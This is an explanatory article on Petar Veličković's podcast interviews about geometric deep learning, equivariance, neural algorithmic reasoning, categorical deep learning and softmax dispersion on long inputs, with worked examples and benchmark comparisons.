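# Petar Veličković's Machine Learning Street Talk interviews on geometric deep learning and reasoning

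## The interviews and the case for building symmetry into networks

Geometric deep learning is the design of neural networks around the symmetries of their data, meaning the changes to an input that leave what matters about it alone, such as shifting a photograph or renumbering the atoms of a molecule. Petar Veličković is one of the four authors of the field's draft textbook. He is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and an affiliated lecturer at Cambridge, where he took his doctorate under Pietro Liò, according to his University of Cambridge biography. He has discussed the subject on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast that Tim Scarfe runs, in three episodes:

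- 19 September 2021: Machine Learning Street Talk's *Geometric Deep Learning Blueprint (Special Edition)* (2021), 3 hours 33 minutes, with his co-authors Michael Bronstein, Taco Cohen and Joan Bruna.
- 8 December 2022: Machine Learning Street Talk's *Categories, Graphs, Reasoning* (2022), 37 minutes, a conversation with Scarfe at the NeurIPS machine learning conference.
- 22 December 2025: Machine Learning Street Talk's *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), 43 minutes, with Andrew Dudzik, Cohen, Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard.

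The show's episode list from October 2024 to November 2026 names him only in the last of these interviews, but it doesn't cover 2023 or most of 2024. The notes for the 2021 special do not mention Keith Duggar, Scarfe's frequent co-host. Only the 2025 episode appears to have a public transcript. Software generated it, and its speaker labels are sometimes wrong, so attributing a remark to Veličković depends partly on what the speaker says about his own work.

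### Networks, graphs and attention

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. A plain layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication. To train the network, we repeatedly run examples through it and adjust the weights to reduce the error. In a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, each layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output. An MLP's design doesn't specify which inputs are neighbours or which are interchangeable.

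A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them, such as atoms joined by bonds or junctions joined by roads. In a graph neural network (GNN), each node holds a list of numbers. At every layer, each node adds up the messages it receives from its neighbours and uses the total to update its list. All the nodes use the same weights.

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Its attention step computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every key, which gives a score (a logit) for each pair. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the values becomes the update. The rest of the layer processes each token separately. One can read attention as message passing on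 a graph where every token neighbours every other and the model computes the strength of each edge from the tokens.

### What symmetry saves

Suppose we know only that the function a network has to learn is Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Learning such a function to accuracy ε in d dimensions takes on the order of ε^−d examples, a bound Bronstein (2024) gives in *Geometric Priors*, at the start of his Oxford lectures on the subject. If ε is one tenth, that is ten examples in one dimension, a hundred in two, and ten billion in ten. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has ten thousand dimensions. No dataset will ever cover a space that large, so any network that succeeds on photographs must rely on regularities in them.

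Symmetry is one such regularity. If the network's answer cannot depend on where the cat sits in the frame, the network can learn from one picture what it would otherwise have to learn from many shifted copies. Graphs have even more equivalent versions, because the nodes of an n-node graph can be listed in n! different orders. That is 3,628,800 orders for ten nodes and over two billion billion for twenty, and an MLP treats each one as a new input. This is why Veličković says in the 2025 episode that building in this symmetry cuts the data a model needs "almost exponentially".

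Counting the orderings shows how many inputs become redundant, but not how much data is saved, because an MLP generalises to some extent between similar inputs and need not see every ordering. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes the idea that the saving equals the size of the symmetry group as an expectation that arrived with the early equivariant networks. Later comparisons found better data efficiency, but they used fixed settings, did not fit a rate, and did not test a deliberately wrong symmetry as a control. The direction of Veličković's claim is well supported, but he bases "almost exponentially" on counting and offers no measurement for it in the episode.

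### Groups, invariance and equivariance

Mathematicians describe symmetries with groups. A group is a set of transformations that includes the one that does nothing. Performing any two members in succession gives another member, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. For example, the rotations of a square picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, and so do the n! reorderings of n nodes.

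Let g·x be the input x after transformation g. A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x, meaning that transforming the input doesn't change the output. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. On the show, Veličković calls a model translation equivariant when it still labels a shifted cat as a cat, but this is strictly invariance. A network that traces the cat's outline is a clearer example of equivariance, because the outline has to move with the cat.

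For example, a very small GNN might have three nodes with the values 1, 2 and 5. One edge joins the first node to the second, and another joins the second to the third. The only rule is that each node replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values. The first node gets 2, the second gets 1 + 5 = 6 and the third gets 2, so the output is (2, 6, 2).

If we list the first two nodes in the opposite order, the values become (2, 1, 5). The edges move with their nodes, so the node with two neighbours now comes first. It gets 1 + 5 = 6 and the others get 2 each, so the output is (6, 2, 2), which is the old output with its first two entries swapped. If we had swapped the values but not the edges, the output would have been (1, 7, 1), which is correct for a different graph. The sum of the outputs is 10 in either node order, so it is invariant.

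By contrast, one unit of an MLP with weights 1, 2 and 3 turns (1, 2, 5) into 20 and (2, 1, 5) into 19. A large MLP might eventually learn to give the same output for every ordering of its inputs, but nothing in its structure guarantees this.

### The blueprint

The 2021 special was about a draft textbook that its writers call a proto-book, in which Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) propose a single recipe for networks of this kind. It has four ingredients:

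1. Linear layers that are equivariant to the chosen group.
2. Nonlinear functions, which the network applies to each position separately.
3. Local pooling, which merges nearby positions into a coarser version of the domain.
4. Invariant global pooling at the end, for tasks that need one answer for the whole input.

The recipe works because a stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. If f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant, then f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)), and the same argument extends to any depth. An invariant function on top then makes the output independent of g. Making every layer invariant from the start would discard the arrangement of the parts too early. A network might detect two eyes and a mouth without detecting whether they form a face. The recipe includes local pooling for a separate reason, which the proto-book discusses as scale separation. Many problems break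 down into local pieces that a network can summarise before it combines them.

| Network | Domain | Symmetry | Equivariant layer | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Grid of pixels | Translations | One small filter, the same at every position | Over small patches, then over the whole image |
| GNN | Nodes and edges | Reorderings of nodes | Message passing | Sometimes over clusters, then over all nodes |
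| Transformer | Set of tokens | Reorderings of tokens | Attention | Usually none locally; an average over tokens if the task needs one answer |

Real networks fit the recipe only approximately. For instance, a convolutional network that pools over two-by-two patches is exactly equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels, and effects at the edges of the image make even that equivariance inexact.

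The finished book has not come out. Joan Bruna's home page at New York University dates it to 2023, but in early December 2026 the authors' *GDL Book* site still listed the MIT Press edition as forthcoming in 2026, with draft chapters free to read.

### Are transformers permutation equivariant?

In the 2025 episode, Veličković says that transformers "at their heart, are permutation equivariant models". He adds that once each token carries its own position information, permuting the tokens in any way doesn't change the response.

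For attention without a mask he is right. Each token's update is a weighted sum over all the tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Position information does not change this so long as it travels with the token. (It does let the model tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because those sentences attach different positions to the same words.)

However, language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 2 and 5, and attention gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. Without a mask, every token gets the average, 8/3. With the mask, the outputs are 1, 1.5 and 8/3. Swapping the first two tokens changes the masked outputs to 2, 1.5 and 8/3, but equivariance would require 1.5, 1 and 8/3. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves the general result that masked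 self-attention is not permutation equivariant.

The difference matters in practice because the mask itself gives the model some information about order. In that paper, removing the position information from the masked attention of a translation model lowered its score on the standard BLEU measure only from 34.71 to 34.49. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work that trained masked transformers with no position information at all, which would not have been possible with unmasked attention.

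The "at their heart" remark does not describe the behaviour of the systems most listeners would have had in mind, because a deployed language model keeps its mask fixed when the words change places. On a charitable reading, the mask is a set of one-way edges, and equivariance returns if those edges move with the tokens, as in the three-node example.

### Can scale replace built-in symmetry?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods with human knowledge built in tend to lose, over time, to general methods that use more computation. By that reasoning, a big enough network with enough data will learn the symmetry by itself. Researchers usually help it by randomly rotating or otherwise transforming the training examples, a technique called data augmentation.

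AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is the awkward case for Veličković because his own employer developed it. According to Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and chose an unconstrained network with data augmentation. Others have also used unconstrained networks for force fields, the models that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) adds a training objective that teaches rotational symmetry to an ordinary transformer, and reports results comparable to the leading models on a large molecular benchmark. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026), making an unconstrained model larger improved its accuracy and brought it closer to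 exact equivariance. The remaining equivariance error had little effect on most quantities a chemist would want.

Someone has to know already that rotations are the relevant symmetry before they can augment data with them or write a training objective around them, so none of this is quite an example of the bitter lesson. The open question is whether that knowledge belongs in the architecture or in the training.

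Brehmer and colleagues tested this directly. They simulated rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained two transformers to predict the motion: a standard one, and one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. With little data, the equivariant model did far better. Augmentation closed that gap, provided the standard model trained on the same examples thousands of times. When both models had practically unlimited data and the same compute budget, the equivariant model still had about half the standard model's loss at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. Its advantage did not grow with the budget. The central estimates of their fitted curves show it shrinking slightly, from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.8, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it may not change at all.

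These results call for caution because the count of operations is idealised, and real training times for models with the same count differed by as much as a factor of ten. The largest compute budget was also only about a millionth of those for the biggest language models of 2024. Cohen co-wrote both this study and the proto-book.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) make a stronger claim for symmetry in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on up to 34 million molecular samples and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. The loss scaled as compute to the power −0.14 for the unconstrained network and −0.40 for the one with the richest built-in rotational structure. Ten times the compute therefore cut the first network's loss by about 28% and the second's by about 60%, so the gap widens with scale. Augmentation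 did not change the unconstrained network's exponent.

The four architectures differ in more than their symmetry, so symmetry may not explain all of the difference in their results. But the exponent also improved within a single architecture when the researchers gave it finer rotational features. They do not have a theory of why the exponent improves. Removing the redundant dimensions should not by itself help this much, because rotations in space have only three degrees of freedom, while a molecule of n atoms has about 3n. The runs were also academic-scale, with each model small enough to fit in the memory of one 40-gigabyte GPU.

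Results from 2026 vary by task. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) built quarter-turn equivariance into a standard image classifier and improved it by an average of 10.3 percentage points across nine datasets. Keeping the orientation information until the end beat discarding it by 5 points, which supports the blueprint's preference for equivariant layers. Augmenting the ordinary classifier with the same quarter turns made it 7.7 points worse, which differs sharply from the result on colliding objects.

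*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) examines networks that model the small-scale motion a coarse fluid simulation cannot resolve. Equivariance helped most when both the model and the dataset were small, as is usual in that field, and mattered less at very large sizes. When the network's input was limited to a single point of the flow, the equivariant version did worse than the plain one at every dataset size. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, reports that several groups have found equivariant models hard to tune and to train at scale.

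Building a symmetry into the network is therefore probably the better choice for a scientist who has a few thousand expensive measurements and knows the symmetry is exact. It is unclear whether this is also better for a company with abundant data and hardware tuned to ordinary transformers, and AlphaFold 3 shows that a capable team can reasonably decide against it.

However, nearly all of this evidence concerns rotations and reflections in space. The symmetry Veličković relies on most is the freedom to list a graph's nodes in any order, and it was built into every network in these comparisons. Both transformers that Brehmer and colleagues tested are permutation equivariant, and all four networks in the force-field study pass messages between atoms, which makes them permutation equivariant too.

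## Algorithms, and why symmetry does not describe them

Permutation equivariance makes a network ignore the order in which we list a graph's nodes, but it doesn't specify what the network should compute on the graph. Veličković wants networks that compute the way classical algorithms do when they sort a list or find the shortest route across a map. In Machine Learning Street Talk's 2025 episode, he recalls hints in the 2021 special that groups might not be enough for this.

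### Running an algorithm inside a network

A shortest-path algorithm works on any map if someone first assigns each road a single number. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) argue that this step loses a lot of information. Their example is a 1955 study of railway bottlenecks by Harris and Ross, who reduced each stretch of line to a single capacity and admitted that estimating those capacities was "to a considerable extent, an art". An algorithm can then find the exact bottleneck of a network that doesn't much resemble the real railway. Having a neural network predict the capacities doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm still treats every prediction as exact.

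Neural algorithmic reasoning instead trains a network to imitate the algorithm, so that the computation runs on learned lists of numbers (vectors). The network has three parts, and training has two stages:

1. Train all three parts on made-up problems with clean inputs. The encoder turns the input into vectors, the processor (usually a GNN) updates them repeatedly in imitation of the algorithm's steps, and the decoder turns the result into an answer.
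2. Freeze the processor and attach a new encoder and decoder that handle real data, such as live traffic readings. Train only these new parts.

Each road now has a vector instead of one number. The training error also passes back through the processor, so the encoder can learn which features of the traffic matter. Veličković and Blundell cite XLVIN, a reinforcement learning system that imitates a planning algorithm in this way. It compared favourably with a system that applied the planning algorithm directly and so, when data was scarce, ran into the single-number bottleneck.

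They concede that calling a known algorithm as an external tool works well when the algorithm fits the problem. An ordinary shortest-path program is also correct on every valid graph, while a processor trained to imitate one has no such guarantee. The plan therefore depends on how faithfully a network can copy an algorithm on inputs larger than its training examples.

### Bellman–Ford by hand

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source s to every other node. It starts with d(s) = 0 and infinity everywhere else. In each round it applies one rule to every edge from u to v, where w(u,v) is the edge's length:

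d(v) ← min(d(v), d(u) + w(u,v))

Suppose the edges are s→a with length 2, s→b with length 5 and a→b with length 1, and all nodes update at once.

| Round | d(s) | d(a) | d(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In round 1, b has only the length of the direct road. In round 2, the update from a gives b a route of length 2 + 1 = 3, and after that nothing changes.

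Each round has the same form as one layer of a GNN. Node u sends node v the message d(u) + w(u,v), and v takes the minimum of its incoming messages and compares it with its old value. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (Dudzik and Veličković, 2022) extends this correspondence to dynamic programming in general, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. Each smaller problem becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes when the answer to one is used to compute the answer to the other.

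In 2019, Xu and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic alignment" for this match between a network's parts and an algorithm's steps. They proved, under simplifying assumptions about training, that a better-aligned network needs fewer examples. For example, if the GNN already takes a minimum over neighbours, its message function only has to learn to add two numbers. An MLP that receives the whole graph at once would have to learn the addition, the minimum and the loop over edges.

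However, ordinary networks multiply and add, whereas Bellman–Ford adds and takes minimums. Both systems obey the same distributive law: a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c in one, and a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c) in the other. Mathematicians call such systems semirings. Dudzik and Veličković use category theory to draw a single diagram that covers both. The diagram shows values being copied from nodes to edges, combined into messages, and collected at the receiving nodes. They also use it to design GNN variants for algorithms that work mainly on edges, and report that these did better on such tasks.

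### What a group leaves out

If the length of s→b is 7 instead of 5, b's distance is 7 after round 1, but round 2 still brings it down to 3. The final distances are the same for both graphs, so you can't tell from them which graph the algorithm started with. A group contains only reversible transformations, so no group contains the one this algorithm performs. Veličković makes this argument in the 2025 episode.

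Taking the minimum discards information even when the program still has the edge lengths in memory. On the original graph, the estimates (0, ∞, ∞) and (0, 9, 9) both become (0, 2, 5) after one round.

A permutation-equivariant GNN can still run Bellman–Ford, and many equivariant functions destroy information, such as one that replaces every node's value with the average. The group describes the changes to the input that a function has to respect, but the function itself need not be reversible. Permutation equivariance is too weak a requirement to single out an algorithm, since even a function that returns zero at every node satisfies it. Veličković wants a requirement that refers to the steps of the computation, and those steps don't form a group.

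He describes two repairs that he worked out with Dudzik. The first drops reversibility and leaves a monoid. An example is numbers under the operation "take the minimum". Infinity is the element that changes nothing, and once min(5, 3) has given 3, no further minimum brings back the 5. Veličković says that this step led to theory about asynchrony, where a network's result does not depend on when each message arrives. A monoid like this one suits that purpose because min(5, 3, 7) is 3 in whatever order the numbers arrive.

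A monoid still requires that any two of its members combine, but some programs can't be combined. A function that turns a graph into a list of distances can't take its own output as input, because a list isn't a graph. The second generalization drops this requirement too, which gives a category. Dudzik's example in the episode is matrix multiplication, where a 2-by-3 matrix can be multiplied by a 3-by-4 matrix but not in the reverse order. A monoid is then a category with a single object, and a group is a monoid in which every arrow has an inverse.

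### A layer as a structure-preserving map

*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024), which Veličković co-wrote, uses this as the basis for a theory called categorical deep learning. Its central idea is that a network layer is a structure-preserving map (a homomorphism) between two algebras of the same kind.

An algebra here starts from a rule for building data, which category theorists call an endofunctor. For lists of numbers, the rule takes any type X and gives "either nothing, or a number paired with an X". An algebra for the rule is a particular X, plus a way to turn whatever the rule builds back into an X. Lists form one such algebra, which turns "nothing" into the empty list and, given a number and a list, puts the number at the front. Single numbers form another, which turns "nothing" into 0 and, given a number and a running total, adds them.

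A structure-preserving map f from the first algebra to the second has to satisfy two equations:

- f(empty list) = 0
- f(h placed in front of t) = h + f(t)

The sum of the list is the only function that does so. For [2, 5, 1] it gives 8. If we place 4 at the front, we can either sum the new list or add 4 to the old total, and both give 12. This equality has the same form as the equivariance equation f(g·x) = g·f(x), except that lengthening a list is not a symmetry. Programmers call such a function a fold.

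If we replace the 0 with a learned vector and the addition with a learned function, the fold becomes a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time with the same weights at every step. Folds over trees become recursive networks in the same way. If the building rule is instead "a group element together with an X", the algebras are group actions and the structure-preserving maps are the equivariant functions of geometric deep learning. To handle the repeated weights, the paper adds another level of arrows that describe how one set of parameters turns into another, for example by copying the same weights to every step.

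The main text contains no experiments. Gavranović and colleagues hypothesize that the theory could have practical uses, such as networks that can learn only well-typed programs or verifiably correct logical arguments.

### Tests on larger inputs

These ideas were being discussed well before that paper. Machine Learning Street Talk's (2022) notes for the NeurIPS interview divide it into chapters on categories, reasoning, extrapolation and graphs. The first chapter concerns Categories for AI, a programme whose five organisers include four of the six people who later wrote the categorical deep learning paper. The graph chapter concerns expander graph propagation, which addresses over-squashing. Messages in a GNN travel one edge per layer, as they do in Bellman–Ford, so as layers are added, a node may need to take in information from an exponentially growing number of others while its own vector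 stays the same length. Expander graphs have few edges but short routes between all their nodes, so they can provide shortcuts for messages.

For an imitated algorithm, the most important kind of extrapolation is size generalisation. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) measures it on thirty algorithms from the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, including algorithms for sorting, searching, graphs and geometry. The standard test, CLRS-30, provides 1,000 training examples of 16 nodes each for most tasks, then tests networks on inputs of 64 nodes. Networks may also train on hints, which record the algorithm's state after each step. Answers are never plain numbers; for Bellman–Ford, each node must point to the previous node on its shortest path, so b points to a in the worked example.

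The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest. A standard message-passing network did well at 16 nodes but scored only 11.83% on the sorting algorithms at 64. The best baseline averaged 50.84% over eight families of algorithms, or about 52% if each algorithm counts equally. The researchers' message-passing network took the maximum of its messages, and it did worse on every task when they used the sum instead, which supports algorithmic alignment. Later that year, *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* raised the number of algorithms scoring above 90% from six to eleven.

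Scores have risen a lot since then. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) keeps a vector for each pair of nodes rather than for each node. To update the pair (i, k), it combines the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible middle node j. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm combines the same pairs when it checks whether a route through j is shorter, but FloydNet learns how to combine them and processes all the middle nodes at once. Its drawback is that the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

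*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses the same arrangement of pairs and middle nodes, but half of the network's channels count the middle nodes that pass learned tests and output only comparisons between the counts. The network learns from final answers alone.

| Network | Hints in training | Average on CLRS-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, Veličković and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | About 52% |
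| *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, 2022 | Yes | 80.04% |
| FloydNet, Yu and colleagues, 2026 | On 10 of 30 tasks | 96.64% |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task, 2026 | No | 97.04% |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks, 2026 | No | 97.20% |

The last figure includes adjustments for two tasks and is 96.92% without one of them. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it will go before backing up, remains a weak point, at 73% with one network per task.

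An average this high doesn't mean that a network has learned the algorithms. As Mohsenvand points out, the longest shortest path in each of the benchmark's Bellman–Ford test graphs has only four to seven edges. Mohsenvand also took networks trained on small graphs and tested them on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of them 63 roads from the source. Networks from three training runs of the general design found the right predecessor for only 58, 27 and 137 towns. Every mistake was at a town at least 27 roads from the source, and no training graph could be more than 15 edges deep. A stricter version, which rebuilds its state from yes-or-no comparisons in every round, got all 250 right in all three runs. However, Mohsenvand had built the rule for adding up route lengths into that version, and therefore reports such tasks separately.

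### Discrete processors

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gets much closer to a real algorithm by restricting what the processor can do. Each node and edge must be in one of a small, fixed set of states, and each node accepts a message from exactly one neighbour per step. Edge lengths and other numbers stay outside the learned vectors. The network can use these numbers only to choose between messages, and can change them only by a few exact operations such as adding and copying.

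They trained this network with hints on six graph tasks, including shortest paths and depth-first search, using graphs of up to 16 nodes. It made no mistakes when tested on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. An older network, tested on breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, got 98.5% of nodes right but no whole graph right. When they removed the fixed states from their network, it did no better than the older ones.

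The restriction also makes a proof possible. With finitely many states and one message per node, a person can list every possible transition and check each against the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this for their trained networks, proving them correct on graphs of any size. This is probably the best evidence that a trained network can execute an algorithm in the full sense. But people supplied the arithmetic, the intermediate states and the number of steps to run. The design also can't average a node's neighbours in one step, as ordinary attention can.

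Without hints, the method failed even on breadth-first search. The networks tended to use their states to label nodes by distance from the source, which works until a graph is deeper than the number of states. Less restricted networks can fail even with hints. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes recurrent networks that learn a solution that works on small graphs but fails on large ones, and attributes the failure to the state they carry from step to step. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) applies the discrete approach to sorting.

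All of this tests only the first stage of the 2021 plan, in which the inputs are clean. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova mention a few applications to real problems but note that the field has no established benchmark for the second stage, in which the processor works on noisy data.

### Has the theory produced better networks?

A sceptic could say that categorical deep learning has mostly restated what people already knew. Equivariant layers, recurrent networks and shared weights existed long before anyone derived them from the theory. The two leading CLRS-30 networks did not come from it either. Yu and colleagues started from Floyd–Warshall, and Mohsenvand from the limit in which attention keeps only its best-scoring candidates. Both networks support algorithmic alignment, but borrowing the structure of Floyd–Warshall requires no category theory.

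The theory's proponents have a reasonable answer to part of this. Taco Cohen argues in Machine Learning Street Talk's 2025 episode that if you write a group as a category and apply the standard definitions, equivariance follows without any cleverness. Recovering known ideas then suggests that the definitions are right, and they can guide research where nobody has found the right idea yet. Gavranović and colleagues add that geometric deep learning usually explains single linear layers, while their theory covers whole blocks and gives a formal test of when weight sharing is correct.

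The episode's narration compares deep learning today to chemistry before the periodic table. That comparison sets a high standard, because the table earned its reputation by predicting elements that chemists later found. To meet that standard, the theory would have to predict an architecture that then outperforms its rivals.

Since 2024, most work has focused on describing and specifying networks. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) replaces the group with a system of logical rules, so the architecture must respect the logic. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) develops a notation in which one description of a model can serve as a mathematical function, a graph or a set of instructions for a computer. *NeSyCat* (2026) gives a categorical account of systems that combine networks with logic, and *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) turns it into working code.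 These results are practical but closer to programming languages than to the predicted architecture.

Another doubt about algorithmic alignment is that general models might make hand-built structure unnecessary. Some evidence suggests that people have been supplying too much guidance. Yu and colleagues found that removing the hints, which train a model to copy the textbook's steps, improved results on most tasks and generally helped on inputs of up to 256 nodes. People may not need to choose the architecture either. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a language model to search for better CLRS networks over many rounds.

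Veličković replies in the episode that a better dataset won't easily fix failures outside the training distribution, especially in reasoning problems. He expects networks to translate the messy world into an abstract form and a more dependable component to carry out the computation.

Mohsenvand tested an arrangement of this kind by attaching a pair-based layer to a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to decide from a list of statements about parents whether one person is another's ancestor. After training on lists of up to 16 statements, the combined model answered every question correctly on lists of 1,000, while the language model alone fell to 44%. On CLUTRR, a benchmark of short family stories, a similar layer raised the same model's score from 33% to 65%, but the best frontier reasoning model in that comparison scored 73% without one. Built-in structure therefore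 still seems worth having when the problem is far larger than the training examples, but a strong general model can already do better without it on short stories.

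## Why softmax attention loses sharpness on long inputs

The discrete networks that stayed correct on graphs of any size had each node accept a message from exactly one neighbour. Ordinary attention cannot make so clean a choice, because softmax gives every item some weight. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the weight on item i is

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ/θ) / (e^(z₁/θ) + … + e^(zₙ/θ))

where θ is the temperature. Lowering it stretches the gaps between logits and moves weight towards the largest. Standard attention keeps the temperature fixed, so we can set it to 1 for now.

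Many algorithmic steps require nearly all the attention weight to be on one item. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of inputs, however many there are. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp, unlike taking the average. Suppose attention has to return the largest value in a list containing one 5 and otherwise only 1s. With weight w on the 5, it returns 5w + (1 − w), which is close to 5 only if w is close to 1.

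In their ICML 2025 paper, they argue that a transformer can't keep w there as the list grows. The logits stay within a fixed range however long the input is. Each new item therefore adds at least some minimum amount to the denominator, while the numerator for any one item can't exceed a maximum. So every weight must shrink towards zero, which they call dispersion.

To get a number out of this, let the logits span at most Δ. If the largest is M, no other is below M − Δ. The top item gets the most weight when all the others sit at that floor, so

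largest weight ≤ e^M / (e^M + (n − 1)e^(M−Δ)) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With Δ = 10, e^Δ is about 22,026.

| Items | Highest possible weight | Highest possible output for one 5 among 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 | 4.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 3.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1.09 |

This form of the bound comes from *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025). Veličković and colleagues use the looser upper bound e^Δ/n and a matching lower bound e^(−Δ)/n, which together show that every weight falls in proportion to 1/n.

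A later layer might learn to map 3.75 to 5, but that only postpones the failure. Once the weight on the 5 is too small for the computer's number format to register, the list with the 5 gives the same result as a list of only 1s, so the network must get one of them wrong.

### What the theorem needs

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, attention over all the items, and a fixed temperature above zero. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors. Continuous layers keep the vectors bounded, and so does attention, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values it averages. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded at every depth, and so do the logits computed from them.

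How long an input has to be before this matters depends on Δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it by running about 4,000 tokens of code through two of Google's open Gemma models. The average range was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) with a range of 5.7 can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. But the widest range in the 7B model was 32.7, and at that width the bound doesn't fall to one half until the input passes 100 trillion tokens. The theorem is right that dispersion comes eventually, but for some heads "eventually" is far beyond any input that anyone will use. (Real weights can fall much sooner, since the bound puts every competitor at the floor.)

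Training could widen the range only by making the query and key matrices larger. According to the paper, this encourages overfitting and makes the wrong item more likely to get the top logit.

### Finding the maximum, and adjusting the temperature

To test the argument, the researchers gave each item in a set one of ten classes and a random priority between 0 and 1. They trained a small network with a single attention head to predict the class of the item with the highest priority, a task on which random guessing would score 10%. The training sets had 5 to 16 items, and the results were averaged over ten runs.

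| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The attention weights did flatten towards uniform as the sets grew, but the task also gets harder for a reason unrelated to softmax. With n items, the average gap between the two highest priorities is 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. A head that has learned to tell 0.90 from 0.96 may rank the wrong item first in a larger set. The paper notes that this happens, which is why setting the temperature to zero, and so putting all the weight on the top logit, would lower accuracy.

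Adaptive temperature is a milder version of that idea. It runs softmax once and measures the entropy of the weights, or how spread out they are. A fitted polynomial then turns the entropy into a temperature of at most 1, and softmax runs again. If the weights are as spread out as an even split among ten items, the formula gives a temperature of about 0.46, which roughly doubles the gaps between logits. The trained parameters stay the same. The gains in the table are statistically significant from 64 items up but never reach four percentage points, and the researchers call the method ad hoc.

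They also asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a sequence and found that the entropy of its first-layer heads rose as the sequence got longer. In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on a text version of the CLRS algorithm tasks. Adaptive temperature helped on nearly all thirty algorithms, with exceptions such as heapsort and bubble sort. In this test, though, applying it only at inference did not work well, because one number often takes up several tokens and a head should not put all its weight on one of them, so they had to apply it during fine-tuning as well.

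### When different inputs end up the same

Dispersion limits how much one token can contribute. A related paper, *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), examines how much of that contribution remains in the vector a language model uses to predict the next token. Veličković also co-authored this paper. Machine Learning Street Talk discussed both papers in an episode of 8 March 2025, but the guest was Federico Barbero. The notes in Metacast's *Transformers Need Glasses!* (2025) list no other guest.

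The paper proves that if you repeat a sequence's last token once more, the final vectors of the original and extended sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. It calls this representational collapse. Because computers store numbers with finite precision, the two vectors eventually become identical, and the model has to give both inputs the same answer. If the repeated token is a 1 and the model is asked to count the 1s, at least one of its answers is wrong.

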